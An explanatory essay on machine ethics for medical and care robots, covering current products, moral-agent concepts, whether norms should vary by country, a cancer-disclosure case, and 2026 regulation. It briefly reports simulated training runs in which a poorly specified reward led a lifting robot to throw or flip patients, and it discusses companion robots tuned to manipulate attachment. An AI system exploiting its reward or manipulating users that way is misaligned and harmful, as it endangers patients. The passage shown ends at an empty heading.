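# Whose norms a medical robot should follow: national values, dignity and machine ethics in health care

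## What a care robot decides and what machine ethics means

A care robot helps look after patients or dependent people at home, in a care home or in hospital. Most of its work and decisions are mundane. When it reminds a woman to take a pill and she says "later", its software has to determine how long to wait and how often to ask again. If its sensors detect someone lying on the bedroom floor, it can call for help at once or first ask whether anything is wrong. If a man says that his chest hurts but that he doesn't want his daughter to worry, a robot that has her number has to decide whether to call her.

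Such moments are ethical because each involves a conflict between things people care about, such as health and being left in peace, or a daughter's wish to know and her father's wish to keep quiet. A good nurse handles them in seconds, usually without thinking of them as ethics. A machine with no nurse beside it needs an answer that somebody supplied beforehand, or a method for working one out.

### Robots in use and on trial in 2026

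In *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, a review of 248 publications, Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025) sort care robots into two overlapping groups. Physically assistive robots fetch, carry and lift, or help a person move. Socially assistive robots talk with people or put them in touch with others. Definitions of a robot vary. The review defines it as a movable machine with a physical body that works automatically or with some autonomy. According to *Robots and labor in the service sector* by Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), Japan's economy ministry requires a robot to sense information, decide on the basis of it, and act physically in response. Yet the official Japanese list of ten types includes monitoring systems, which few visitors would recognise as robots. These systems help staff notice that a resident has left the bed or fallen.

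Monitoring systems are also the most common type in Japan. In 2017, 26% of the 857 Japanese nursing homes that Eggleston and colleagues studied had a robot, and 14.9% had a monitoring robot. The International Trade Administration's *Japan Healthcare Caregiving Technologies*, a more recent US government market note, gives adoption rates of about 30% for monitoring and communication devices and 0.5% for toileting aids.

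ElliQ, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics and on sale since 2022, is one of several talking robots sold as ordinary products. It looks like a small lamp with a swivelling head beside a touch screen. Unlike a smart speaker, it speaks first, greeting its owner, suggesting stretching exercises and giving medication reminders. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Forget Gen Z*, interviewed an 88-year-old user in New York State who likes the company but sometimes has to tell the device to leave him alone for a while. ElliQ therefore decides when to interrupt, but its maker does not let it make weightier decisions. The company tells people who recruit users that ElliQ has no fall detection and is not an emergency device. According to the company's blog, if a user reports severe pain, ElliQ offers to contact people in the address book and sends a text message only after the user agrees.

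Navel, a 72-centimetre talking robot with large eyes, is the care-home counterpart. Its Munich manufacturer counted 100 in daily use in residential homes at the time of the hundredth delivery in March 2026, according to heise online's *Soon 100 social robots from Navel Robotics in use*. *Social Robotics in Long-Term Care* (2026), a case study from the International Federation of Robotics, describes what use involved in a pilot in two German homes. Staff started each session, stayed with the resident for its 10 to 30 minutes, and stepped in when the conversation needed help. The robot could not move around on its own. Residents enjoyed it, but the homes measured no drop in workload, and staff often spent more time rather than less. Navel chooses what to say next within a session, but people make nearly all the other decisions.

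A University of New Hampshire laboratory is testing a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 in a flat in Durham, New Hampshire, with Brian Marquis, who has dementia. Several times a day, the robot rolls into the living room and asks him whether he wants to exercise. It also prompts him to eat lunch and drink water. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), which describes the trial, adds that humanoid robots remain far from useful in most homes. A Cornell University group has put a feeding robot in a home for a month, according to The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026). German developers are building MuRoC, a logistics robot for hospital wards that can also interact with patients, as idw's *Roboter-Kollege für die Station* (2026) reported in November.

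Robots already help staff to lift people. In 2017, 7.7% of the Japanese nursing homes that Eggleston and colleagues studied had a transfer aid, which helps move a resident between, for example, a bed and a wheelchair. Aids worn by the care worker were more common than separate machines. Robots that lift a person without a care worker's help are still prototypes. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid called AIREC moving a 15 kg medical mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair without human intervention, which the team believes is a first for a humanoid. The robot can lift only about 35 kg, far less than most adults weigh. The team trained the control software in simulation and then replayed the resulting movements on the real robot "open-loop", meaning that it did not adjust to what it sensed and would have continued the same motion even if a frightened patient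 had grabbed the bed rail.

The talking robots that people can buy decide when to speak, what to say, and whether to offer a call or a message. The transfer aids in nursing homes assist a care worker, and robots that lift a person without a worker's help are still prototypes. In 2026, designers working before delivery and staff in the room make most of the morally important choices about care robots, though the trials are clearly meant to shift some of those choices to the machine.

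### Values, norms and two ways of building them in

A value is something people consider worth protecting, such as health, privacy or dignity. A norm is a standard for what one should or should not do in a kind of situation. "Health matters" expresses a value but doesn't specify what a robot should do, whereas "Remind a person who has missed a dose, and stop if she refuses" is a norm. An engineer must then turn the norm into a design constraint, a testable limit on what the robot may sense, store, say or do, such as at most two reminders in an hour and none after a spoken refusal. People who agree on the value can still disagree about the norm, or accept the norm but dispute whether two reminders is the right number.

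Machine ethics is the study of how machines can take moral considerations into account in their own decisions. The phrase "take into account" covers two quite different arrangements, and Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, has a useful vocabulary for them. An implicit moral agent is a device whose construction reflects a value. An explicit moral agent recognises morally relevant information, represents the options open to it, and picks among them by moral criteria. (There is also a residual class, moral impact agents, whose effects matter morally although nobody designed them to. A hoist that jams and leaves someone stuck in bed would be one.)

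AIREC is a good example of the implicit kind. To make the transfer more comfortable, its designers chose which parts of the robot should stay close to which parts of the person's body. They also cut off the reward for progress towards the wheelchair whenever the robot lost close contact with the person. Without these aids, the reward covered little more than bringing the robot's hands to the body and the body to the chair. Five simulated training runs of the longer transfer with that reward produced one robot that carried the person upside down by the ankles, two that launched the person into the air, one that flipped the person through a full circle, and one that succeeded. The finished system does much better, but it has no representation of comfort or harm, and the concern for the patient is entirely in how the team set up the training.

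ElliQ's consent step is implicit too. The software requests consent and sends nothing without it, rather than weighing the father's wish for silence against his risk of a heart attack.

Misselhorn compares an explicit moral agent to a chess program, which represents the position on the board and selects among permitted moves in order to win. An early example from ethics is Jeremy, an advice program by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen, named after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. For each possible action, the user enters how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be for each person affected, from 2 down to −2, and how likely it is, as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program then finds the action with the best balance of pleasure over suffering. In the case of the father with chest pain, telling the daughter might annoy him (−1, probability 0.8) and relieve her (2, probability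 0.5). If each score is multiplied by its probability, the total is −0.8 + 1.0 = 0.2. Silence scores zero, so the program would advise telling her. If his annoyance were scored −2, the total would fall to −0.6 and the program would advise silence. Although the arithmetic is impartial, Misselhorn points out that the person entering the estimates may be biased.

Christopher Cloos's proposed Utilibot would monitor one user's pulse, blood pressure and other vital signs, combine them with a medical history and readings from the home, and choose the action it estimates would benefit that user most. If it detected signs of a stroke, for example, it might make an emergency call. Cloos deliberately leaves out everyone else's welfare because he expects family and friends to be mostly able to look after themselves.

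One may object that the programmers decide in all these cases, and that calling the machine a moral agent only hides their role. Misselhorn replies that chess programmers do not prescribe each move, and that the makers of the Go program AlphaGo could not have done so, since it plays far better than they do. That seems right about particular outputs, but it does not settle the criterion for judging them. The rules of Go defined winning for AlphaGo, but no rulebook defines a good outcome for the man at breakfast. Misselhorn concedes most of this by calling such machines moral agents only in a functional sense. They follow the norms they are given without reflecting on them or challenging them, and they cannot bear responsibility, so somebody still has to choose the norms.

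### The four principles of medical ethics

Medicine already has four widely shared principles to start from in making that choice. The robots above give an everyday example of each.

Autonomy means respect for a person's own choices. The robot in New Hampshire asks Brian Marquis whether he wants to exercise now, and waits for a yes or a no. Beneficence means doing the person good, which is the purpose of the robot's prompts to eat and drink. Non-maleficence means avoiding harm, and a humanoid that trips and falls on someone with limited mobility would clearly fail to do so. Justice concerns who gets the benefits and who carries the burdens. ElliQ costs $250 to start and at least $40 a month, so access will depend on price except where a public body supplies it free, as New York's Office for the Aging does. Leineweber and colleagues add a fifth principle from the ethics of artificial intelligence,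 explicability, which roughly means that people can understand how a system reaches its results and who is accountable for them.

The four principles cover what is at stake but are not ranked. If Marquis refuses water all afternoon, respecting his autonomy means dropping the subject, while beneficence means continuing to try, and his dementia makes it unclear how much weight his refusal should have. Johan Hoorn raises a harder version of this problem in *Machine Medical Ethics* (van Rysewyk and Pontier, 2015), an early collection of essays that set out the field's agenda. He asks whether a robot should obey every command of a patient with advanced dementia, and offers a test of responsibility in which the priority among the four principles can vary.

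The collection's editors listed as open questions which ethical theory should constrain a medical machine, whether it needs a theory at all, and when machines should share praise or blame with people. Contributors disagreed about which theory to use. The Andersons defended a set of duties that hold unless a stronger duty overrides them, while Gary Comstock and Joshua Lucas preferred a form of utilitarianism. Comstock and Lucas showed that their method could reach the same verdict on the medical case the Andersons had examined. This agreement is mildly reassuring for people who must build such machines before philosophers settle on a theory, but one case is weak evidence.

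Tatjana Kochetkova was more cautious in her chapter. She would confine medical machines to "consensus cases", where a professional code of conduct already exists, and would make them explicit moral agents without giving them full moral status. This works best where the code is specific. A code can require a carer to respect a refusal, but it is unlikely to say how long to wait between reminders or when a machine may ring a patient's daughter about a concern. Mark Waser added that the machine needs a way to recognise a situation beyond its competence and bring in a human specialist, which suits those gaps better.

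### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

Designers can give a machine moral guidance in three standard ways. In a top-down approach, they supply principles and the software applies them to each case. For example, if the principle is that reminders after a clear refusal are wrong, the robot stays silent once the user has clearly refused. The principles may be as general as "maximise utility" or as narrow as a rule for medication. SLEEC rules, which put social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms into a "when, then, unless" form, are a narrow kind. In a bottom-up approach, designers train a system, such as a neural network, on many human judgements about particular cases instead of writing principles, and the system extends the pattern to new cases. A hybrid approach fixes a framework of values in advance and lets the machine learn how to apply it in context. For example, the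 robot might always treat health and autonomy as relevant but learn from one user's reactions how many reminders count as nagging.

### Three questions to keep apart

People who argue about the ethics of care robots tend to mix up three questions, and the father's chest pain shows why they need separate answers. One question is whose norm applies. National law may cover health data, local custom may be that a daughter should know, a nurse's professional duty may favour disclosure, and the father himself has asked for silence.

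Even if everyone agreed that his wish prevails unless his life is in danger, someone would still have to turn that norm into a constraint on the robot. "In danger" has to be defined as something the robot can detect, and a tabletop device that detects the word "pain" has much less information than a machine that reads an ECG. Someone also has to decide what the message contains and who receives it.

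A system that learns may not keep to a constraint once it has one. Two of the simulated training runs without AIREC's added safeguards produced a robot that launched the patient into the air and failed the transfer, because the reward for bringing the body closer to the wheelchair did not rule out throwing. Navel's makers keep updating it based on experience in care homes, which gives it new ways of interacting. Engineers may need to retest a promise of discretion after each update.

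## Should a robot's ethics change from country to country?

*Machine ethics*, an article from the trade publication HealthManagement, considers software that would detect by satellite which country it is in and switch to the ethical norms that apply there. The article's example is a self-driving car that can no longer avoid a fatal crash. One country might prescribe self-sacrifice and another might put rescue first whatever the risk, and recoding the car for each would be easy. The article calls such programming strange and asks whether people could instead agree on a standard across cultures. For elderly care, it leaves open how insistently a system should remind people to take their medication and when the system should inform relatives.

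A robot could switch norms between countries with a simple lookup table. It would find its position, match it to a country and load that country's list of norms. Writing the list would be hard, as a single bedside question shows.

Suppose a 78-year-old woman is in hospital after a scan. The doctors have found cancer and told her son, who has asked everybody to keep it from her because he believes the news would crush her. One evening a talking robot with access to her record brings her a glass of water, and she asks it whether she has cancer. It can tell her, deny it, decline to answer, or call a doctor. (Declining is less neutral than it looks. If the robot has answered all her other questions that day, she will draw her own conclusion.)

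### Four meanings of "national values"

"National values" can mean a country's laws, its majority opinion, its professional codes, or a cultural tradition many of its people share. These can lead to different answers to the woman's question, even within one country.

Law is the easiest to put in a table. Section 630c of Germany's Civil Code obliges doctors to explain the diagnosis to the patient. It names exceptions for treatment that cannot wait and for a patient who has expressly declined the information, but not for a son's request. Article 1219 of China's Civil Code also requires staff to explain the illness to the patient, but directs them to close relatives when informing the patient is impossible or inadvisable. A robot could load a fairly clear norm in Hamburg, but the norm it would load in Shanghai depends on a judgement about this particular woman, which it cannot make from its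 location alone.

Professional norms can reverse within one country. In *What to Tell Cancer Patients* (1961), Donald Oken reported that about 90% of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. Dennis Novack and colleagues asked doctors in Rochester, New York, similar questions and reported in 1979 that 97% preferred to tell. A robot that followed American medical norms would have kept the son's secret in 1961 but told his mother by 1979.

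*Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination* (1997), by Ruiping Fan, a philosopher in Hong Kong, describes a cultural tradition that would support the son. Under the East Asian principle Fan sets out, the family decides about treatment together, and a good decision preserves its members' harmonious dependence on one another. Speaking to the son first is ordinary good practice under this principle.

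Majority opinion is harder to determine than it sounds, because poll results may well depend on whether the pollster asks people about their own diagnosis or their mother's.

Of the four, only law has borders that a robot can locate by satellite. People take their traditions with them, so a family from Shanghai still has the same expectations when it arrives in Hamburg. A robot can learn from its position only which statutes bind the hospital that runs it.

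### Reasons for letting norms vary

The most serious reason to let a robot's ethics vary by country is democratic legitimacy. Reasonable people disagree about some questions, such as how much risk of an undiscovered fall to accept in return for not being monitored in the bedroom, but someone has to settle them. The people who will live with the robots, and pay for them through taxes or insurance, have a better claim to do so than an engineering team abroad, and they can vote out a government that settles them badly.

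Hospitals also have a legal duty. A German hospital cannot let a machine answer the woman's question if it treats her son's wish as final, regardless of the manufacturer's views on family harmony.

Local care arrangements also matter. Where relatives wash and feed patients and speak to the doctors for them, a robot that deals with a woman without her son's knowledge could jeopardize the help she will need when she gets home.

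Some official texts give local morality a formal role. *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), from China's science ministry (科学技术部), sets out general AI ethics norms under which developers should follow the ethics of the country or region. The same passage also appeals to the fundamental interests of humankind, so local morality is not the only authority even there.

The democratic argument justifies less than its supporters tend to assume. Voting gives authority only to rules that people, including patients, made by a fair procedure, and keeping bad news from old people is usually a habit that nobody voted on. In the woman's case, legitimacy is a good reason for the robot to comply with the disclosure law but a weak reason for it to follow the custom.

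### Reasons against

Human rights limit what a majority may do to a person, so they would serve no purpose if a majority could suspend them. The Council of Europe's 1997 Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine entitles everyone to know any information collected about their health, and it requires respect for a person's wish not to know. Both rights belong to the woman, and her son has no say in either.

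A national setting will also be wrong for people who differ from the national average. For a woman from Shanghai who lives in Hamburg, the German list would reflect the law but possibly not her wishes. A list based on her origins could be worse, since she may have moved partly to get away from relatives who decided everything. Many people who never left Shanghai would also want to know about their own medical condition.

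A majority can also be unjust. In a country where most people believe that a husband should decide whether his wife has an operation, a robot programmed with that norm would refuse to discuss the operation with her. Human nurses can quietly make exceptions to such a custom, and some surely do, but every copy of the robot's program would apply it in the same way, which could make the custom harder to escape.

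Whoever fills in the table may also know little about some of the countries in it. A company that sells robots in thirty countries probably employs designers in two or three. It will test its home norms thoroughly and may fill in the column for Kenya from a market report. This worry also counts against a single worldwide setting, because a maker can easily mistake its own habits for universal ones.

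Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who wrote the Jeremy program with a third author, defend universal ethical standards. According to the Great Bend Tribune, they disagree with academics who deny that such standards exist and with those who would derive them from popular consensus. The newspaper's example of the consensus approach is the Moral Machine project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which asked people online how a self-driving car should behave in an unavoidable fatal accident. Susan Anderson wants ethicists to teach robots because ordinary people's record of behaviour is "pretty bad". She hopes for a theory that all rational people worldwide could accept, and expects considerable agreement if people think about how they want robots to treat them.

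That is a shrewd way to put the question, since it asks everyone to imagine being the patient rather than the son. On this view, the right answer to the woman would be the same in Hamburg and Shanghai, other things being equal. But the Andersons' own duties to respect autonomy and to minimise harm conflict here. Ethicists do not all rank these duties alike, and someone would have to choose which ethicists to ask.

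### Why disagreement does not prove relativism

Many arguments for local norms begin with the fact that people in different countries hold different moral views. Moral relativists also claim that each view is right for the people who hold it, but this does not follow from the disagreement. When doctors in two countries disagree about whether a drug works, nobody concludes that it works in one country and fails in the other. A relativist can reply that drugs have effects that can be discovered, whereas morality is only convention. The relativist may be right, but that is a further claim about what morality is, which no survey of attitudes could establish.

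Relativism also gives an odd account of reform. If convention made concealment right in Chicago in 1961, the few doctors there who told patients the truth acted wrongly until enough colleagues joined them. It seems more natural to say that their colleagues joined them because there were already good reasons to tell the truth.

Relativism cannot require every country to be tolerant, though many people find it attractive because it sounds tolerant. "Respect the norms of other countries" is a norm meant for every country, but under relativism, norms bind only where people accept them. A country that believes in exporting its values would therefore do nothing wrong by exporting them, whether through robots or by other means.

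People can share values and still disagree about norms. The son and a doctor who favours telling his mother both want to spare her suffering, but they disagree about whether the news will crush her, and perhaps about how much treatment could still achieve. American practice may have changed partly because, as doctors gained more treatments for cancer, a diagnosis gave patients more to act on. A universalist can accept this, because the same morality can recommend different conduct in different circumstances, much as the same concern for health leads to different doses for different patients.

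These arguments do not prove universalism either, because they leave open which norms are right. But they do imply that when people in a country see an issue differently, a robot's designer should find out what else is different there, such as the available treatment, the role of relatives or what patients ask for. Any of these might justify a different setting, though a difference of opinion alone would not.

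### The 84 documents and the East-West contrast

An ethics standard presented as universal may still reflect regional values. In 2019 Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 AI ethics guidance documents from around the world, most of them from private companies and government agencies. Jecker and Nakazawa (2022) build on the results in *Bridging East-West Differences in Ethics Guidance for AI and Robotics*. Eleven values recurred, though none appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency, justice or fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy each appeared in most of them, while beneficence, freedom and autonomy, trust, sustainability, dignity and solidarity each appeared in a minority. Jobin and colleagues called this a "negativity bias", meaning that the drafters seemed more concerned with preventing harm than with doing good.

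Jecker and Nakazawa suspect that the bias is also Western, largely on evidence from cultural history. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" in 1921, a robot orders the extermination of humanity, and many Western films since have also shown robots as a threat. The best-known robot of post-war Japan is Mighty Atom, a friendly android boy whom the cartoonist Osamu Tezuka created in 1951. Japan's ageing population and looming shortage of workers also give people there a practical reason to welcome robots. Jecker and Nakazawa recommend hybrid guidance that makes more room for the six less frequent values.

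Jecker and Nakazawa are right that a document meant to apply worldwide can reflect local habits. Assigning the two lists of values to two civilisations is harder to justify. An American bioethicist or a German lawyer might name autonomy and dignity first, though both are on the Japanese list. Counting the documents that mention a value does not measure how strongly anybody holds it, and companies that fear lawsuits have another reason to write about harm. The paper's own stories also don't divide neatly by culture. *R.U.R.*, which a Tokyo theatre staged in 1924, influenced Tezuka's Mighty Atom. A Japanese repair firm held temple funerals for Sony's robot dogs, but American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan reportedly held funerals for bomb-disposal robots too. Jecker and Nakazawa say they do not attribute these attitudes to everyone in a region, or only to people there, a caveat that would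 be lost if a robot loaded "Japanese values" from a table.

Research on such differences is called intercultural roboethics. *The Quest for Roboethics* (Capurro, 2011) describes it as the study of how people perceive robots in cultures with different moral backgrounds. It is meant to prepare for comparing norms, work that Capurro considered still in its infancy. Capurro also warns against confusing ethical thinking about robots with attempts to make robots think ethically.

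The warning applies to much of the East-West literature. In an abstract reproduced in Capurro's survey, for example, Naho Kitano attributes Japanese warmth towards robots to animism and "Rinri", the Japanese term for ethics. If Kitano is right, a patient in Osaka may be happier than one in Hamburg to have a robot at the bedside. But affection for robots is not evidence of what the robot should tell her about her scan.

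### Confucian, Buddhist and African accounts

Writers in several non-Western traditions think the usual ethical theories are wrong to start from a separate individual who chooses or calculates, because people exist in and through their relations with others. This objection is more fundamental than the complaint that guidelines neglect these writers' countries.

Fan's Confucian principle of family-determination gives the son a standing in the decision that German law does not, but it does not give him control, because the mother belongs to the family too. If she is asking a machine about her illness at night, the family may have stopped deciding together, and a robot that treated one relative's instruction as the family's decision would be misapplying the principle.

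*The anthropomorphization of AI and the concept of Buddhist compassion* (Miao, 2026) starts from the doctrine of non-self, which holds that nothing exists independently of its relations. Miao wants designers to draw on four attitudes that Buddhists cultivate: goodwill towards all beings, the wish to relieve suffering, joy in the happiness of others, and even-mindedness. Miao would turn the wish to relieve suffering into a software component, a "compassion driven ethical governor", that uses sensor data to look for distress, confusion or unmet needs. If it found any, it could alter the robot's planned action, give priority to relieving the suffering, or call for help.

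In the hospital, such a governor might well detect fear in the woman's voice, but it is less clear what it should do next. A comforting lie would probably calm her fastest, while telling her the truth with a doctor beside her might spare her weeks of suspicion. Even-mindedness means not rushing to provide quick relief, but to follow that principle the software would need to estimate her suffering over weeks, and the bedside sensors register only how she sounds tonight.

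Miao's account does not support national settings either. Goodwill in the Buddhist sense extends to strangers and even adversaries, and Miao concludes that a robot's kindness should not depend on who the user is. Although this idea comes from one tradition, it is meant to apply to robots everywhere.

The same is true of ubuntu, the southern African idea that people become persons through other people. Sabelo Mhlambi, in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), argues that the builders of AI have treated rationality as the mark of a person, and offers ubuntu as a better foundation for governing the technology. A relational view can favour telling the mother as easily as it can favour her son. If she is the only one who does not know, every conversation in her last months is one-sided, and she loses the chance to settle quarrels and say goodbye.

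### A shared core with local detail

A popular compromise is to fix a few norms for all countries and leave the rest to local rules. For the woman's question, the shared norms might forbid the robot to say anything false about her health and require it to fetch a human when she asks something it may not answer. Local rules could settle who tells her the news, whether the son is in the room, how bluntly the doctor speaks and how quickly someone must come.

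Deciding what belongs in the core is difficult because fewer people generally share a core that settles more cases. People almost anywhere would accept "Respect the patient's dignity," but it would not help here, because the son believes he is protecting his mother's dignity. "Tell patients the truth when they ask" would settle the case, but the families Fan describes would reject it.

People in different countries can probably agree on little more than a ban on false statements. A family that wants to control when a patient hears bad news can accept a robot that does not answer. Some families would want the robot to deny that the patient has cancer, but this would soon stop working, because once patients learn that the robot lies about diagnoses, even those who are well have no reason to believe its reassurance.

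### Letting those affected decide

Normative individualism holds that only the individuals whom a decision affects can ultimately justify it, so they must be able to accept it. Families, cultures and nations count only because they matter to their members. Dietmar von der Pfordten, a German philosopher of law, has developed this view in most detail.

The woman is the person most affected. Her son will care for her and grieve for her, but the information concerns her body and her remaining time. The hospital should find out what she wants before the question becomes urgent. On admission, a nurse could ask how much she would like to know about her illness and whom the doctors should talk to. If she answers that her son deals with such things, the robot should leave the subject to him and the doctors, whether the hospital is in Hamburg or Shanghai. If she wants to hear everything herself, his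 request should not stop the doctors from telling her. The robot's conduct then varies from patient to patient. It may also vary between countries, without anyone programming it to, if their patients choose differently.

Fan could object that asking her privately already imposes the Western principle, because it treats her as the one who decides, including whether to involve her family. The question may also frighten her, because healthy people seldom hear it. These objections have some merit, and a tactful nurse might instead raise the matter with the whole family present, or notice how much the patient asks. But someone still has to find out what she wants, and her nationality is a poor guide to that.

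The phrase "able to accept" raises a harder problem. A son who is furious about a decision tonight might accept it in a year, and a patient with advanced dementia may be unable to accept or reject anything. The theory therefore needs an account of what people would accept under better conditions, but philosophers who offer such accounts tend to conclude that people would accept views the philosophers already held. Even so, when a patient is competent and can answer questions, normative individualism gives better guidance than any table of national values because it uses information about that patient.

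These positions differ more on what the doctor should do than on what the robot should do. A robot at a bedside at night may have no information about whether the diagnosis is final or whether the patient has ever said how much she wants to hear. In that case it should neither deny the cancer nor disclose it. It should tell her that a doctor has to answer her question, call one, and record that she asked, so that the staff cannot quietly forget it. Miao, von der Pfordten, a defender of German law and most families of the kind Fan describes could all accept this. People who know the patient and can answer for the result can then argue about whether to tell her.

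### What states require at the end of 2026

The newest and most specific rules are the ethics guidelines for the research and development of intelligent robots that China's science ministry issued on 30 November 2026. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) summarises the principles: putting people first, safety under human oversight, privacy, fairness and inclusion, and accountability. The guidelines are advice rather than law, since an official ethics committee drew them up as a reference for researchers and institutions, according to 谷 (2026), in *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力*. The principle of putting people first includes protecting human dignity and people's autonomy in making decisions, and does not put the family above the individual.

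温 (2026), in *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*, reports that China's ethics guidelines set special requirements for care robots. Developers of robots for children, older people and people with disabilities should carry out a dedicated risk assessment and design against over-reliance, emotional manipulation and improper inducement. If a robot is meant for long-term companionship, they should also assess whether users will become attached to it and find it hard to stop using it. They should build in a way to end the interaction and the relationship. They may not optimise for longer use or stronger attachment.

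That last rule is unusually concrete, because an inspector could check whether a company's software rewards minutes of conversation. It also addresses a real market. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) describes life-size companion humanoids from the Chinese firm UBTech that recognise more than 20 emotions. The firm had over 13,361 pre-orders by early July, more than ten times its total sales of full-size humanoids in 2025, and has said that the robots are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners".

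Robots that keep learning after delivery, or change in other important ways, face further requirements. Developers should specify which decisions the robot may take alone and at which points a human has to confirm. They should repeat the risk assessment and, if necessary, the ethics review after a major technical update, a new function, a gain in autonomy or a move to a new setting (刘, 2026, *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*). Li Tao of Nankai University told the newspaper that oversight has to be a practical ability to understand, judge and intervene. By that standard, a stop button would provide little oversight if the night nurse responsible for it had forty patients.

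The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but much of what matters for care robots does not apply yet. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, including harmful manipulation and harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, both banned since February 2025. Enforcement of the Act and of new transparency rules began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Clancy (2026) notes in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that the duty to disclose the use of a chatbot applied from that month, even though legislators had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. A talking robot with large eyes in a Munich care home raises the same issue of disclosure as a bank's chatbot, especially when the resident has dementia.

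The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the parliament's research service updated in October 2026. The rules were delayed partly because the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that manufacturers were supposed to follow. By October 2026 they had published one of these standards, on quality management.

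A robot's legal category determines which rules it will face. A medical device with AI comes under both medical-device law and the AI Act's high-risk rules, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. For a robot that counts as a machine, the main technical requirements for high-risk AI will come through the EU's Machinery Regulation, under an amendment dated 27 July 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). A robot that lifts patients could plausibly count as either, depending on what its maker says it is for. A tabletop companion with no medical purpose may face little beyond the AI Act's bans and transparency duty, unless it reads emotions, which the Commission includes among its high-risk examples.

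China and the EU both want people to know when they are dealing with a machine, grade their demands by risk, and single out manipulation of vulnerable people, but they draw the line on manipulation differently. The EU bans manipulation that is harmful, so a regulator has to show harm or its likelihood. A product can breach the Chinese guidelines through its design goal alone. For example, a companion robot tuned to keep a lonely man talking for an extra hour each evening would breach them. A European regulator might struggle to show that the extra hour harmed him, but could impose a fine if it did show this.

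South Korea already had a Robot Ethics Charter when Capurro wrote his survey, which includes it as an annex. The country's general AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, classes AI in health care and medical devices as "high-impact" and requires companies to tell users in advance that a product relies on such AI. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Japan's 2025 AI law contains no fines and relies on official guidance and the cooperation of companies. None of these instruments settles whether a robot may tell a patient that she has cancer, which remains a matter for medical law and the people treating her.

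Rules can also differ within a single country. Northern Ireland still follows many EU rules on goods that no longer apply in the rest of the United Kingdom. In a note dated 31 July, Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) assessed how the EU amendment would change approval and market access for machinery with AI. A company that sells the same lifting robot in Belfast and Liverpool may therefore have to meet two sets of requirements.

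## What people in different countries expect of a care robot

Laws and guidelines leave many choices to the designer, such as how often a robot should repeat a reminder and whom it should call after a fall. Designers could ask people in each country what they want and build in the answers. That would make sense if people in one country agreed with each other noticeably more than with people elsewhere, and if the questions were about how a robot should behave. Most international surveys on care robots have instead asked whether people would like to have one.

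### Japan, Ireland and Finland

*Exploring Perceptions toward Home-Care Robots for Older People* (Suwa, Tsujimura and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed comparison. It reports a survey, run between November 2018 and February 2019, of 1,004 people aged 65 or over, family carers and care professionals: 528 in Japan, 296 in Ireland and 180 in Finland. Asked whether they would use a home-care robot to look after a relative, 70% of the Japanese, 67% of the Irish and 53% of the Finnish respondents said yes, at least to some extent. Almost the same percentages said they would use one for their own care.

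Ide, Suwa and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative study to elucidate factors explaining willingness to use home-care robots*, analysed 525 Japanese, 163 Irish and 170 Finnish answers to a questionnaire. They ran a separate regression for each country to estimate how strongly each item goes with willingness to use the robots when the other items in the model are held constant. The coefficients are standardised, so Ireland's 0.445 for interest in robot news means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on interest scored 0.445 standard deviations higher on willingness.

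| Predictor of willingness | Japan | Ireland | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in news about robots | 0.262 | 0.445 | 0.212 |
| Positive impression of robots | 0.217 | 0.205 | 0.319 |
| Willingness to take part in research and development | 0.188 | 0.222 | 0.263 |
| Convenience matters | 0.163 | – | – |
| Robot should help with moving around | 0.132 | – | – |
| Robot should alert family and helpers to unexpected changes | – | 0.150 | – |
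| Design matters | – | – | 0.246 |
| Share of variation explained (adjusted R²) | 38% | 53% | 50% |

The top two rows are not very surprising, since they mean that people who like robots would like to use one. The country-specific rows don't necessarily mean that a robot should raise alarms in Ireland but look good in Finland. A predictor only separates willing people from unwilling people within a country, and a feature that nearly everybody wants cannot do that. Alerts to family and helpers were among the five most wanted functions in all three countries, so the Irish result does not mean that Japanese or Finnish users can do without them. The questionnaire also had 48 items, and with that many, a few will probably be predictors in one country but not another by chance.

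More importantly, being willing to use a robot is different from judging what it would be right for the robot to do. For example, a Finnish woman who wants a handsome robot may still object to it phoning her daughter.

Some of Suwa and colleagues' questions came closer to norms by asking who should decide whether to use a robot. About 90% of respondents in all three countries agreed that the user should decide. If the user cannot decide, 93.7% in Japan would leave it to family members who know the user well, compared with 83.1% in Finland and 76.4% in Ireland. In Japan, 44.6% thought a health professional should assess the case and decide, compared with 61% in Finland and 74% in Ireland.

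This fits the picture of a family-centred Japan, but the Japanese were also the least likely to say that the decision should depend on how useful the robot is to the family (66.9%, against roughly 80% in the other two countries). Perhaps they trust relatives to speak for the user but don't think the relatives' own convenience should count for much. All these questions concern who should decide whether to let the robot into the home, so they don't cover what it should do when the user refuses a pill.

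### How large the national differences are

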